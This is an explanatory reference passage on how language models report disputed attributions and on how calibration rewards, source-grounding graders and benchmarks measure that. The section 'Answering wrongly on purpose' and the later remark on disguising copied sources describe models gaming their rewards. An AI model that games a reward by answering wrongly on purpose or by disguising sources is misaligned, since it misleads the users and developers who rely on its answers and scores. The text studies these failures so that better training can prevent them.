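The percentages rest on guesses, and the newsletter may not be independent of Wygal, because she moved in the same student Christian circles. But with the thresholds calculated earlier, they support giving a name without a hedge in spring 2008, with a hedge in August 2008 and December 2009, and without one again from 2014. All four answers were right when given. "Niebuhr did not write it" would have been wrong throughout, even in August 2008, when it might have seemed well informed.

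News stories from 2008 are still online, and a model that retrieves one may describe the dispute as ongoing. Shapiro's later article should take precedence because it includes the evidence that changed his mind. A full report could still mention that Wygal may have contributed to the final form, since the 1932 sentence isn't a prayer and lacks the third part. The idea itself is much older, since the Stoic philosopher Epictetus began his handbook by separating what is in our power from what is not.

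### Whether the answer may change with the language

Many German readers learned that the prayer was by Friedrich Christoph Oetinger, an eighteenth-century theologian. In 1951 Theodor Wilhelm, a professor in Kiel, included the prayer in a book he published under the pseudonym Friedrich Oetinger, and readers took him for the earlier man. An answer in German should mention this, because the asker has probably seen the wrong name, but an answer in English can leave it out. Both should credit Niebuhr, with the same date and confidence.

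OpenAI's rule for objective questions is that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The same ought to hold for the language the user writes in. A bilingual reader who compared the answers in two languages could then find different explanations and examples, but no contradictions.

Radio is a harder case, because people in different countries may mean different things by "inventing" it. Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg in May 1895 and used it to detect lightning. In June 1896, Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent on a system for sending messages. If Russian speakers more often mean the first public demonstration of a receiver, Popov is more often the right answer for them, and a model could reasonably name him first in Russian and Marconi first in Italian.

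A national preference can be hidden in the choice of criterion, and stating the criterion removes most of that risk. "Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895, and Marconi patented a complete signalling system in 1896" is equally true for Russian and Italian readers, whichever half comes first. A different choice of criterion can't justify the language gap that Guey and colleagues measured for Popov, since about half of the answers in other languages left him out.

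A business that builds on a model may want its answers to favor one side. A Popov museum, for example, could instruct its chatbot to present his case. OpenAI generally allows developers to set a point of view, but warns that some forms of deliberate deception break its usage policies. Arguing that Popov deserves more credit seems fine, but the chatbot should not give a visitor the wrong year for Marconi's patent.

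### Answers to a settled, a leaning and an open question

Whether Einstein defined insanity as doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results is settled about as firmly as a negative can be:

> There is no evidence that Einstein said it. The first known claim that he did dates from 1990, 35 years after his death, and the saying was in print without his name by October 1981. Nobody knows who wrote it.

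Calling the attribution "disputed" would be a mistake here, because no informed source defends it. The same answer works if the question was when Einstein said it, since it corrects the premise before giving the dates. The answer leaves out the claim that Einstein never said it, because nobody could prove that.

The question of who first blamed spinach's reputation for iron on a misplaced decimal point has a leading candidate:

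> The story about the misprint probably came from a Dutch professor named den Hartog. The oldest known version is from a 1972 lecture by the British nutritionist Arnold Bender, who credited den Hartog. Most people cite a 1981 article by Terence Hamblin instead. There is no sign that the misprint happened.

"Probably" is justified because the case rests on Bender's word alone, although he was crediting someone else and had little reason to make it up. The last sentence goes beyond the question, but without it the reader might still believe the misprint.

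Who first conceived the calculation behind backpropagation is still open:

> Informed sources disagree about who invented reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Andreas Griewank writes that Gerardi Ostrowski was using it around 1965, while Jürgen Schmidhuber credits Seppo Linnainmaa, whose 1970 thesis contains the oldest known description. A dated program or letter of Ostrowski's from the 1960s would probably settle the question.

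This answer describes the disagreement, the thesis and the kind of document missing without hedging. Adding "possibly" to either name would make the answer vaguer but no more accurate.

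## Training models to acknowledge disagreement

Models often give a name without mentioning that it is disputed because their training rewards such answers. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually improve its answers by reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that compares each answer with a key, or a reward model, which is a model trained to grade another model's answers.

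Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability that Linnainmaa first conceived the calculation behind backpropagation and a 40% probability that Ostrowski did. If the answer key contains one name, and a match scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering "Linnainmaa" earns 0.6 on average, however certain the model sounds. "I don't know" earns 0, and so does an accurate report that Griewank and Schmidhuber disagree, unless the grader is unusually lenient.

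### Why right-or-wrong grading favours one name

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that confident errors begin in the first stage of training and survive later stages because of how developers test models. Some facts, such as a person's birthday or the year of a little-read thesis, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only by having read them. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a model fits its training text well, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

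Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests penalise declining. A guess has some chance of being right, so it always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a scale, but its rubric may still put "I don't know" below an answer that contains invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human graders also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them.

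OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Ranking them by right answers puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

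The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model what a mistake costs. Each question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that has probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

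Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call questions that include their scoring rules "open rubrics". They also tested a simple precaution on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced right ones, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question removes that reason. The precaution would do little for backpropagation, though, because a model that names Hinton both times would still give that answer.

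Kalai and colleagues raise some of the objections to the scheme themselves. An answer can be something other than right, wrong or "I don't know". At a threshold of 75%, the model that gives Linnainmaa 60% should decline, even though it could name both candidates and explain the dispute. The framework also doesn't account for mistakes about what the user meant. Their example is a model that answers a question about mobile phones when the user meant landlines. "Who was first?" is often ambiguous in the same way.

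The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a test writer can't know for every user. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating them at least makes the grading fair. For attributions, a more serious problem is that a threshold only helps if the model's confidence is well founded. If a model assigns 95% confidence to Hinton because it was trained on pages copied from one another, it will name him at every threshold below 95%.

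Test scores also can't fully explain why models guess. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the SimpleQA questions even though the usual ranking penalises this, so developers can evidently train models to be cautious when they want to. But a model that learns only when to decline hasn't learned to report a dispute.

### Paying for an honest probability

A model can convey more if it states how confident it is. To train this, the grader needs a proper scoring rule, a score that is best, on average, when the stated probability equals the real one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and a confidence $q$. The reward is

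$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term penalizes any gap between stated and real confidence. It is zero when $q = p$, leaving $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely name and stating its real confidence in it. The table applies this to the 60% and 40% beliefs about Linnainmaa and Ostrowski.

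| Answer | Average score, right or wrong only | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa, 100% confident | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Linnainmaa, 60% confident | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Linnainmaa, 50% confident | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Ostrowski, 40% confident | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Ostrowski, 100% confident | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| An invented name, 0% confident | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the same model rewarded only for correct answers. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, was 0.03, compared with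 0.37 for the other model.

A model that is right 62% of the time could attach "62% confident" to every answer and have a calibration error near zero, but this would tell the user nothing about any particular answer. A second measure is therefore needed, which is how often the model gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. RLCR reached 69%, while the model trained on right and wrong stayed at 50%. RLCR's confidence figures are an improvement, but they still separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

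The benefit shrank on unfamiliar material. Across six other tests, including obscure trivia and mathematics, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is large enough for a model to present a likely attribution as settled. Questions about disputed inventions would also be unfamiliar unless developers included some in the training.

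Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy, but Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found larger losses when they trained models with RLCR on mathematics. On similar problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with ordinary training. For a version of Llama, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, lost only 0.6 points. These results don't contradict the formula, which describes the best possible strategy, not how easily training will find it.

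Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the method penalises any gap between that confidence and the model's confidence in the answer; if the answer is wrong, it penalises any confidence in the reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising the Qwen2.5 model to 56.5% and the Llama model to 56.7%, with better calibration than RLCR. Lee and Lee were comparing their own method with a rival, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

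### Listing the rivals

A model trained with RLCR still gives only one name. An answer such as "Linnainmaa, 60%" conveys the uncertainty honestly but still erases Ostrowski by omission.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend the method to lists. The model gives $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence, and the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

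where $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right. Suppose the model lists Linnainmaa at 0.6 and Ostrowski at 0.4, and exactly one of them is right. The first sum is then always 1. If Linnainmaa is right, the average squared error is $(0.4^2 + 0.4^2)/2 = 0.16$ and the reward is 0.84. If Ostrowski is right, the error is $(0.6^2 + 0.6^2)/2 = 0.36$ and the reward is 0.64. The average is

$$0.6 \times 0.84 + 0.4 \times 0.64 = 0.76$$

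Putting 100% on Linnainmaa and 0% on Ostrowski would score 0.60, so giving honest figures scores higher here too. The 0.76 isn't comparable with the 0.36 for a single name, because a list gets full credit for correctness if either name is right.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR, which they ran three times per question. The table gives the results for medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks.

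| Task | Accuracy of the top answer, single to list | Right answers in three, single to list | Length in tokens, single to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% to 43% | 0.65 to 0.77 | 1,378 to 510 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 17% to 19% | 0.22 to 0.27 | 1,782 to 622 |
| Programming | 27% to 48% | 0.89 to 1.38 | 518 to 251 |

The lists contained more right answers on all three tasks and used less than half as much text. But the first diagnosis was right much less often. Training wasn't the only cause, because asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses reduced the accuracy of its first diagnosis to 32%. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the list, which may be part of the reason. A 12-point loss would matter for attributions, because a short answer names one person first and many readers will remember only that name.

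The fixed length of the list is a bigger obstacle. If a model must give three answers when asked who made backpropagation widely known, it has to add two rivals to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. It loses very little reward if it assigns the rivals almost no confidence, so the reward doesn't discourage padding. A model trained this way could learn to divide its confidence sensibly among claimants without learning to recognize when there is only one. Developers would need to let the length vary and slightly penalize each extra name.

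### Answering wrongly on purpose

A badly balanced reward can train a model to give wrong answers. If the penalty for poor calibration is too large, the safest strategy is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence in it, because that is perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026).

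The arithmetic is short. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, a model that answers honestly earns on average

$$p - k\,p\,(1-p)$$

while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Honesty pays less than nothing whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, that means any answer the model considers less than 50% likely. In a dispute with three claimants at 45%, 30% and 25%, the model would do better to reply "Unknown" at 0% than to name the leader. RLCR uses $k = 1$, the largest weight that never makes this profitable.

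Some other proper scoring rules create the same problem. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 100%. If this score is added to a reward of 1 for a right answer, honesty no longer earns the highest expected reward when confidence is below about 65%, which would include the 60% for Linnainmaa.

To test whether models find these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The figures are percentages of correct answers on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random and on the easier part of DeepMath, a set of math problems.

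| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| RLCR with a double Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Right or wrong plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Doubling the penalty eliminated about a sixth of the model's correct answers to easy HotpotQA questions and more than half of its correct answers to hard ones. The model had apparently learned to abstain where it was least confident, and by the end of training it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Contested attributions would be among the first questions affected. The same doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, so this loophole doesn't always do damage.

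Tan and colleagues also show that these confidence rewards and the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues are two forms of one idea. Imagine that the examiner draws the threshold $t$ at random and that stating confidence $c$ commits the model to answering whenever $t$ is below $c$. If low thresholds are more likely than high ones, with density $2(1-t)$, the average reward for a right answer is

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

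and for a wrong one it is

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Half of the thresholds in this imaginary exam are below about 29%, so RLCR mostly tests decisions in which a wrong guess does little harm. An attribution that will go on a monument calls for more weight on high thresholds. Drawing all thresholds with equal probability adds that weight and remains safe from hacking in theory, but in Tan and colleagues' experiments it reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. For now, developers can't choose how cautious a model is and expect its accuracy to stay the same.

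### Grading how an answer uses its sources

All the rewards described so far depend only on whether an answer matches a key, not on how the model reached it. A search assistant can cite ten copies of one newspaper story and get full marks if the story happens to be right. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that reads the question, all the retrieved documents, the answer and its citations. It applies six tests in order and stops at the first failure. The grade is the number of the failed test, or 7 if the answer passes all six. The examples in the right-hand column apply the tests to backpropagation.

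| Grade if it fails here | What the grader checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim cites an existing, relevant document | The answer names Linnainmaa without a citation |
| 2 | At least two cited sources support the claim | It cites one page |
| 3 | Those sources have at least two independent evidence roots | It cites three pages that repeat one article |
| 4 | The answer acknowledges any real conflict among the documents | Some pages credit Ostrowski, but the answer doesn't mention this |
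| 5 | It attributes each side of a conflict to a source, or summarises agreement without overstating or understating it | It says "sources disagree" and stops |
| 6 | If there is a conflict, it weighs the sources sensibly | It follows an unsourced blog over a dated document |

For the third test, reposts, paraphrases and stories based on the same press release count as one root. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses count as two roots, even if they covered the same event. A page that summarises what several outlets reported adds no new root.

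A model can pass the sixth test while leaving a dispute open if its answer explains that the evidence is too weak to decide, names what is missing and avoids a confident conclusion. The answer about Ostrowski that ends by asking for a dated program or letter from the 1960s would pass.

Zhao and colleagues used the tests to audit 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had passed the service's own check for correct answers.

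| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| One source only | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages with one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Ignored a conflict | 32 | 12.5% |
| Didn't attribute the disagreement properly | 16 | 6.3% |
| Overstated or understated an agreement | 9 | 3.5% |
| Weighed the sources badly | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every test | 85 | 33.2% |

A third of the answers (85) presented copies as corroboration, and another third (also 85) passed every test. Only five of the passing answers had to deal with a conflict, while 32 other answers ignored one. The true number of ignored conflicts may be higher, because grading stopped before the fourth test for 112 answers. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the data show that checking the final answer misses most of these faults.

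### Training a model on those grades

Too few ordinary answers reach the later tests to train a grader. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept real questions and search results, added documents where a case needed a conflict or an independent source, and rewrote the answers to fail at chosen points. At first, a crude rule based on date format, clean text and length found 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms, so a grader could have learned to look for those signs instead of judging the evidence. The researchers changed the formatting until the rule found none. Other models then checked the grades, and human experts decided which examples to keep. The resulting benchmark, CSEG-Bench, has 1,160 answers.

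Their reward model started as Qwen3-4B, which graded 38.3% of those answers correctly. Training it to imitate a larger model's explanations raised this to 54.7%, and adding reinforcement learning on the verdicts raised it to 83.9%. One much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% without special training but wrote 6.4 times as much text per judgement. The extra text matters because training can require hundreds of thousands of judgements.

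The researchers then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B. They kept the search results fixed, so that the model could improve only by using them better, and gave no reward for being right. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers to 512 questions. The mean grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers graded 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

Much of the rise came from learning to cite anything at all. Before training, 186 of the 512 answers had no valid citation, and afterwards only 20 did. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean grade rose from 3.88 to 4.32, a gain of 0.44 instead of 1.36. The number of answers that relied on a single root increased from 123 to 172 because more answers reached the third test, but the share of those that failed it fell from 43% to 35%. Among answers that reached the fourth test, the share that ignored a conflict fell from 39%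 to 35%. The training therefore had only a modest effect on independence and conflict.

The grades could also rise without the answers improving if the model learned to make copies look independent. Zhao and colleagues describe a sensible check that uses cases where all the support in the search results traces back to one source. No honest answer can get above a 3 in these cases, so any higher grade must come from a grading error or from a model that has learned to disguise its sources. The paper gives no result for this check. The separate grader offers some protection, but it followed the same six tests and could be fooled in the same way.

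Zhao and colleagues distinguish grounding from truth. A high grade means that an answer represents the retrieved documents well, but the documents can be wrong. If a search returned only two independent interviews, and both named Hinton as the inventor of backpropagation, an answer that named him could get a 7. They recommend using the grades alongside a check for correctness and don't claim that their training made answers more accurate.

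The order of the tests also suits historical questions poorly. An answer that cites only Linnainmaa's thesis fails the second test and gets a 2. One that cites three copies of a newspaper story gets a 3, and one that ignores a rival but has two independent sources gets a 4. The dated thesis may be better evidence than any of those sources. A model could pass the third test by also citing a historian who had examined the thesis, since independent checking counts as a separate root, but often nobody has done that checking. A grader for attributions should let one secure primary source pass the second and third tests when the claim is only that a document existed by a certain date.

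### Finding an answer key for an open dispute

Calibration rewards teach a model to estimate how likely its answer is to match the answer key. If the key is right, that is also how likely the answer is to be true. But if a key compiled from popular web pages credits Hinton with backpropagation, the reward will train the model to state 95% confidence in Hinton, and the result will score as excellent calibration. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of right answers, and the RLCR experiments used trivia, mathematics, diagnosis and code, which have answer keys, unlike open disputes.

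Experts can supply part of the training target. If six of ten historians credit Linnainmaa and four credit Ostrowski, training on their answers with the Brier score will lead the model to give Linnainmaa 60%. This is the share of experts who credit him, not necessarily the probability that he was first, since the experts may all have relied on the same later account. Still, it is a much better target than a count of web pages. Expert time is expensive, and the people who know a dispute best are sometimes parties to it, as Griewank and Schmidhuber are.

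Experts can judge more reliably whether a dispute exists than who is right. Under RLCR, a model that is rightly 95% sure that informed sources disagree about who conceived the calculation has an expected reward of $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, compared with 0.36 for naming Linnainmaa at 60%. However, the grader has to specify both statements in advance, because a model that could choose between them would always report the state of opinion, which is safer, and would stop naming anyone. Tan and colleagues leave a related choice open for questions with too little information, where a model could either say with full confidence that the information is insufficient or guess with almost no confidence.

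Disputes that have since been resolved provide a different kind of answer key. A developer could give a model only the documents available in August 2008, ask who wrote the Serenity Prayer, and grade its answer by the evidence from 2014. Naming Niebuhr with 75% confidence would earn 0.94, while naming him with 100% confidence would earn 1, so a single case rewards overconfidence whenever the leading candidate is correct. Training would need many cases, including plenty in which the challenger turned out to be right, or the model would learn to dismiss every challenge to a famous person's authorship.

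Models may also have learned the outcome in training. A model trained on text from after 2014 has probably learned that Niebuhr wrote the prayer, and hiding the later documents doesn't undo that. Only disputes resolved after the model's training data ends are a fair test, and there are few of those. They also aren't typical, because a dispute gets resolved when a decisive document survives, and many disputes have no such document.

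Dates of earliest known evidence would provide more cases, because dictionaries and quotation researchers regularly publish older finds. In early 2019, for example, a developer could have asked a model how likely it was that someone would find an older version of the insanity saying by the end of the year. The Knoxville clipping would have settled the question that July. Such cases would train a model to estimate how reliable a first recorded date is, but not to judge which of two rivals deserves the credit.

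Graders can assess how a model uses its sources without knowing who is right, so they can cover questions that may never be resolved. Training on these grades can teach a model to count independent sources, report conflicts and say who holds which view, although it can't teach the model who was first. A good answer about an open dispute mostly requires those habits. Developers could therefore use these grades for every question with retrieved documents, use expert judgements to teach models when a dispute is real, and reward naming the right person only when the evidence supports a definite answer.

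## How to test whether a model reports disputes well

Developers who train a model to report disputes can't use most factual tests to check whether the training worked, because the people who write those tests throw out the disputed questions.

### Tests with one right answer

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* how they built SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 questions on which Kalai and colleagues tried their precaution against guessing. Each question had to have a "single, indisputable answer". One person wrote the question and its answer, and a second person answered it independently. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the second person also considered the answer indisputable. In a later check, they counted contradictions between reputable sources, such as those over the date when Richard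 Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, as errors in the data.

SimpleQA may not be a good test of attributions, even though about a third of its answers are dates and a quarter are people. The researchers required sources from at least two websites for each answer, but two websites can rely on the same original source, as Wikipedia and the BBC did on Popeye.

Later tests filter out disputed questions more strictly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, partly by removing 101 that were ambiguous or whose sources gave more than one answer. *Thomson*, a model report from August 2026, still uses this version. For *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), three annotators checked each question that models must answer from memory. They had to mark the answer "Inaccurate" if the topic was disputed, and the researchers discarded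 the question unless a simple correction could fix it. For questions that require a web search, all three annotators had to agree that no other answer could be right.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite or remove ambiguous questions. A question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became one about which Privy Council case decided in 2020 did so. A model should likewise supply the missing detail when someone asks who was first.

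Some benchmark questions are still about origins. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes one from AA-Omniscience about the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The answer key gives one year, and a model gets no extra credit for explaining that this is the date of the earliest known use.

The grading rules also don't reward reporting a dispute. Haas and colleagues grade an answer that lists several candidates without committing to one as "not attempted", the same as "I don't know". This makes sense when only one answer is right, because a model could otherwise list guesses until one matched, but the rule also applies to an accurate report of a dispute. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, which discourages guessing but doesn't reward reporting a dispute either.

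Counting hedges is a poor way to test whether a model reports disputes well. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test that counts hedging words and disclaimers on controversial and settled topics. It assumes that a well-calibrated model hedges on at least 67% of contested topics. Including settled topics is sensible, but "Griewank puts Ostrowski first, while Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa" contains no hedging words, so the test might well treat it as overconfident. "Hinton arguably invented backpropagation" would count as hedged, even though it leaves out both Ostrowski and Linnainmaa.

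Hedges are a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of unhedged ones, and three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. When a question lacked the context needed to identify its subject, only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the gap before answering. "Who was first?" usually leaves out the criterion for being first, so a test of attributions should check whether the answer supplies one.

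### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare an answer with the documents behind it, so they don't need an answer key. The method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it.
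3. A calculation combines the labels into two scores, and lower is better for both.

A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of claims that are conflicted. ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) measures how much of the relevant evidence contradicts the answer. For $n$ claims, it is

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{s_i+c_i}$$

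where $s_i$ is the number of documents that support claim $i$ and $c_i$ is the number that contradict it.

Suppose a model answers "Marconi invented radio" after retrieving six pages that credit Marconi and three that credit Popov. The answer's only claim is conflicted, so CS-C is 1. CS-R is $3/(6+3) \approx 0.33$. A method that checked only whether some document supports the claim would give the answer a perfect score.

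Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from existing datasets to measure how well models detect conflicts. Each of its 2,293 items pairs a claim with several documents, and 1,280 of them contain a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 93.5% of all items, including 90.1% of those with a conflict and 97.7% of those without. GPT-5.4-mini was right on 92.8% of all items and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 93.1%.

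But most of the items without a conflict were easy. For 934 of the 1,013, the researchers combined a supporting document with random documents about other questions. The remaining 79 used real web pages on controversial questions, and the three models' accuracy on these was 83.5%, 86.1% and 70.9%. Those pages are more like the results of a search for a disputed inventor, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice than in the overall results.

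Some of the benchmark's labels were also wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 errors and found that the label was wrong in 28 of them. This suggests the model did better than its score, but they didn't check the cases where the model and the label agreed, and both could be wrong in those.

The researchers then used ConflictScore to test whether instructions make models' reports more balanced. They gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 controversial subjects and asked for short reports. The first prompt didn't mention conflict, the second told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and the third added detailed rules on hedging and attribution. The table gives the average CS-C.

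| Model | No instruction | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions made little difference, and Qwen's score was worst under the detailed rules. With only 100 reports per prompt, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Feeding the results back to the model helped more. Liu and colleagues used a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models answered using ten search results. If ConflictScore found a conflict, the model received the conflicting evidence and answered again. This raised the accuracy of all four models by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. The gain over models that were only told to watch for conflicts was 0.8 to 2.2 points. Those models answered only once, so part of this gain may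 come from the second try.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best, correcting 37 of its 50 wrong answers to the questions with detected conflicts and changing five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one case of a right answer made wrong, a model had said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. A model could drop a correct attribution to a forgotten inventor in the same way if most pages credit someone else.

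### When a balanced answer scores badly

Liu and colleagues suggest why detailed instructions didn't help. A model that follows them may write "A reports X; B reports Y", and the first step can split this into two claims that each take one side. The table shows how much this matters for the nine pages about radio.

| Answer | Documents for and against each claim | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marconi invented radio" | 6 for, 3 against | 1 | 0.33 |
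| "Popov invented radio" | 3 for, 6 against | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Six pages credit Marconi; three credit Popov", kept whole | 9 for, 0 against | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split in two | 6 for, 3 against; 3 for, 6 against | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Thomas Edison invented radio" | 0 for, 9 against | 0 | 1 |

Once split, the sentence that reports both claimants scores worse on CS-R than the one that leaves out Popov, so the metric would penalise the wording that suits an open dispute. Keeping related statements together, an option Liu and colleagues mention, fixes the problem but makes the score depend on how the software divides the text.

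The Edison answer gets the best possible CS-C score because a claim that no document supports doesn't count as conflicted. CS-R does penalise the mistake, but neither score would penalise an accurate history of radio that named nobody.

ConflictScore also counts all documents equally. If the six pages that credit Marconi all copied one article and the other three were independent, counting independent sources instead of pages would change the CS-R of "Marconi invented radio" from 0.33 to $3/(1+3) = 0.75$. Liu and colleagues did not try grouping copies, but they did try having a model judge the documents' trustworthiness before it answered again, which raised one model's accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

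*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the splitting problem by checking pairs of answers. Its benchmark, NatConfQA, records which answers to a question conflict and which are compatible, and a model grades whether a response presents the right pairs as conflicting. For the origins of backpropagation, the answers "Ostrowski" and "Linnainmaa" conflict over who conceived the calculation, but both are compatible with Rumelhart having made it known. A response that presents all three as rivals reports three conflicts, only one of which is real, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3. A response that names only Linnainmaa has a recall of 0. "Griewank credits Ostrowski, while Schmidhuber credits Linnainmaa" has a recall and precision of 1.

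The benchmark includes 269 questions with a conflict and 408 without one, so it can show whether a model reports real disputes and whether it invents them. But its questions are about health and climate, and a test of attributions also needs to cover dates, criteria and copied sources.

### A test for disputed attributions

The design that follows is this reference's own construction. Nobody has run it, and the scores in the worked example are invented.

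The test begins with cases that are settled, cases where the evidence leans one way, and cases that are still open. *DeflectBench* (2026) sets a precedent by sorting 80 claims into true, consensus, genuinely contested and false.

| Case | Example | Good answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Who made backpropagation widely known? | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in 1986 | Calling it disputed |
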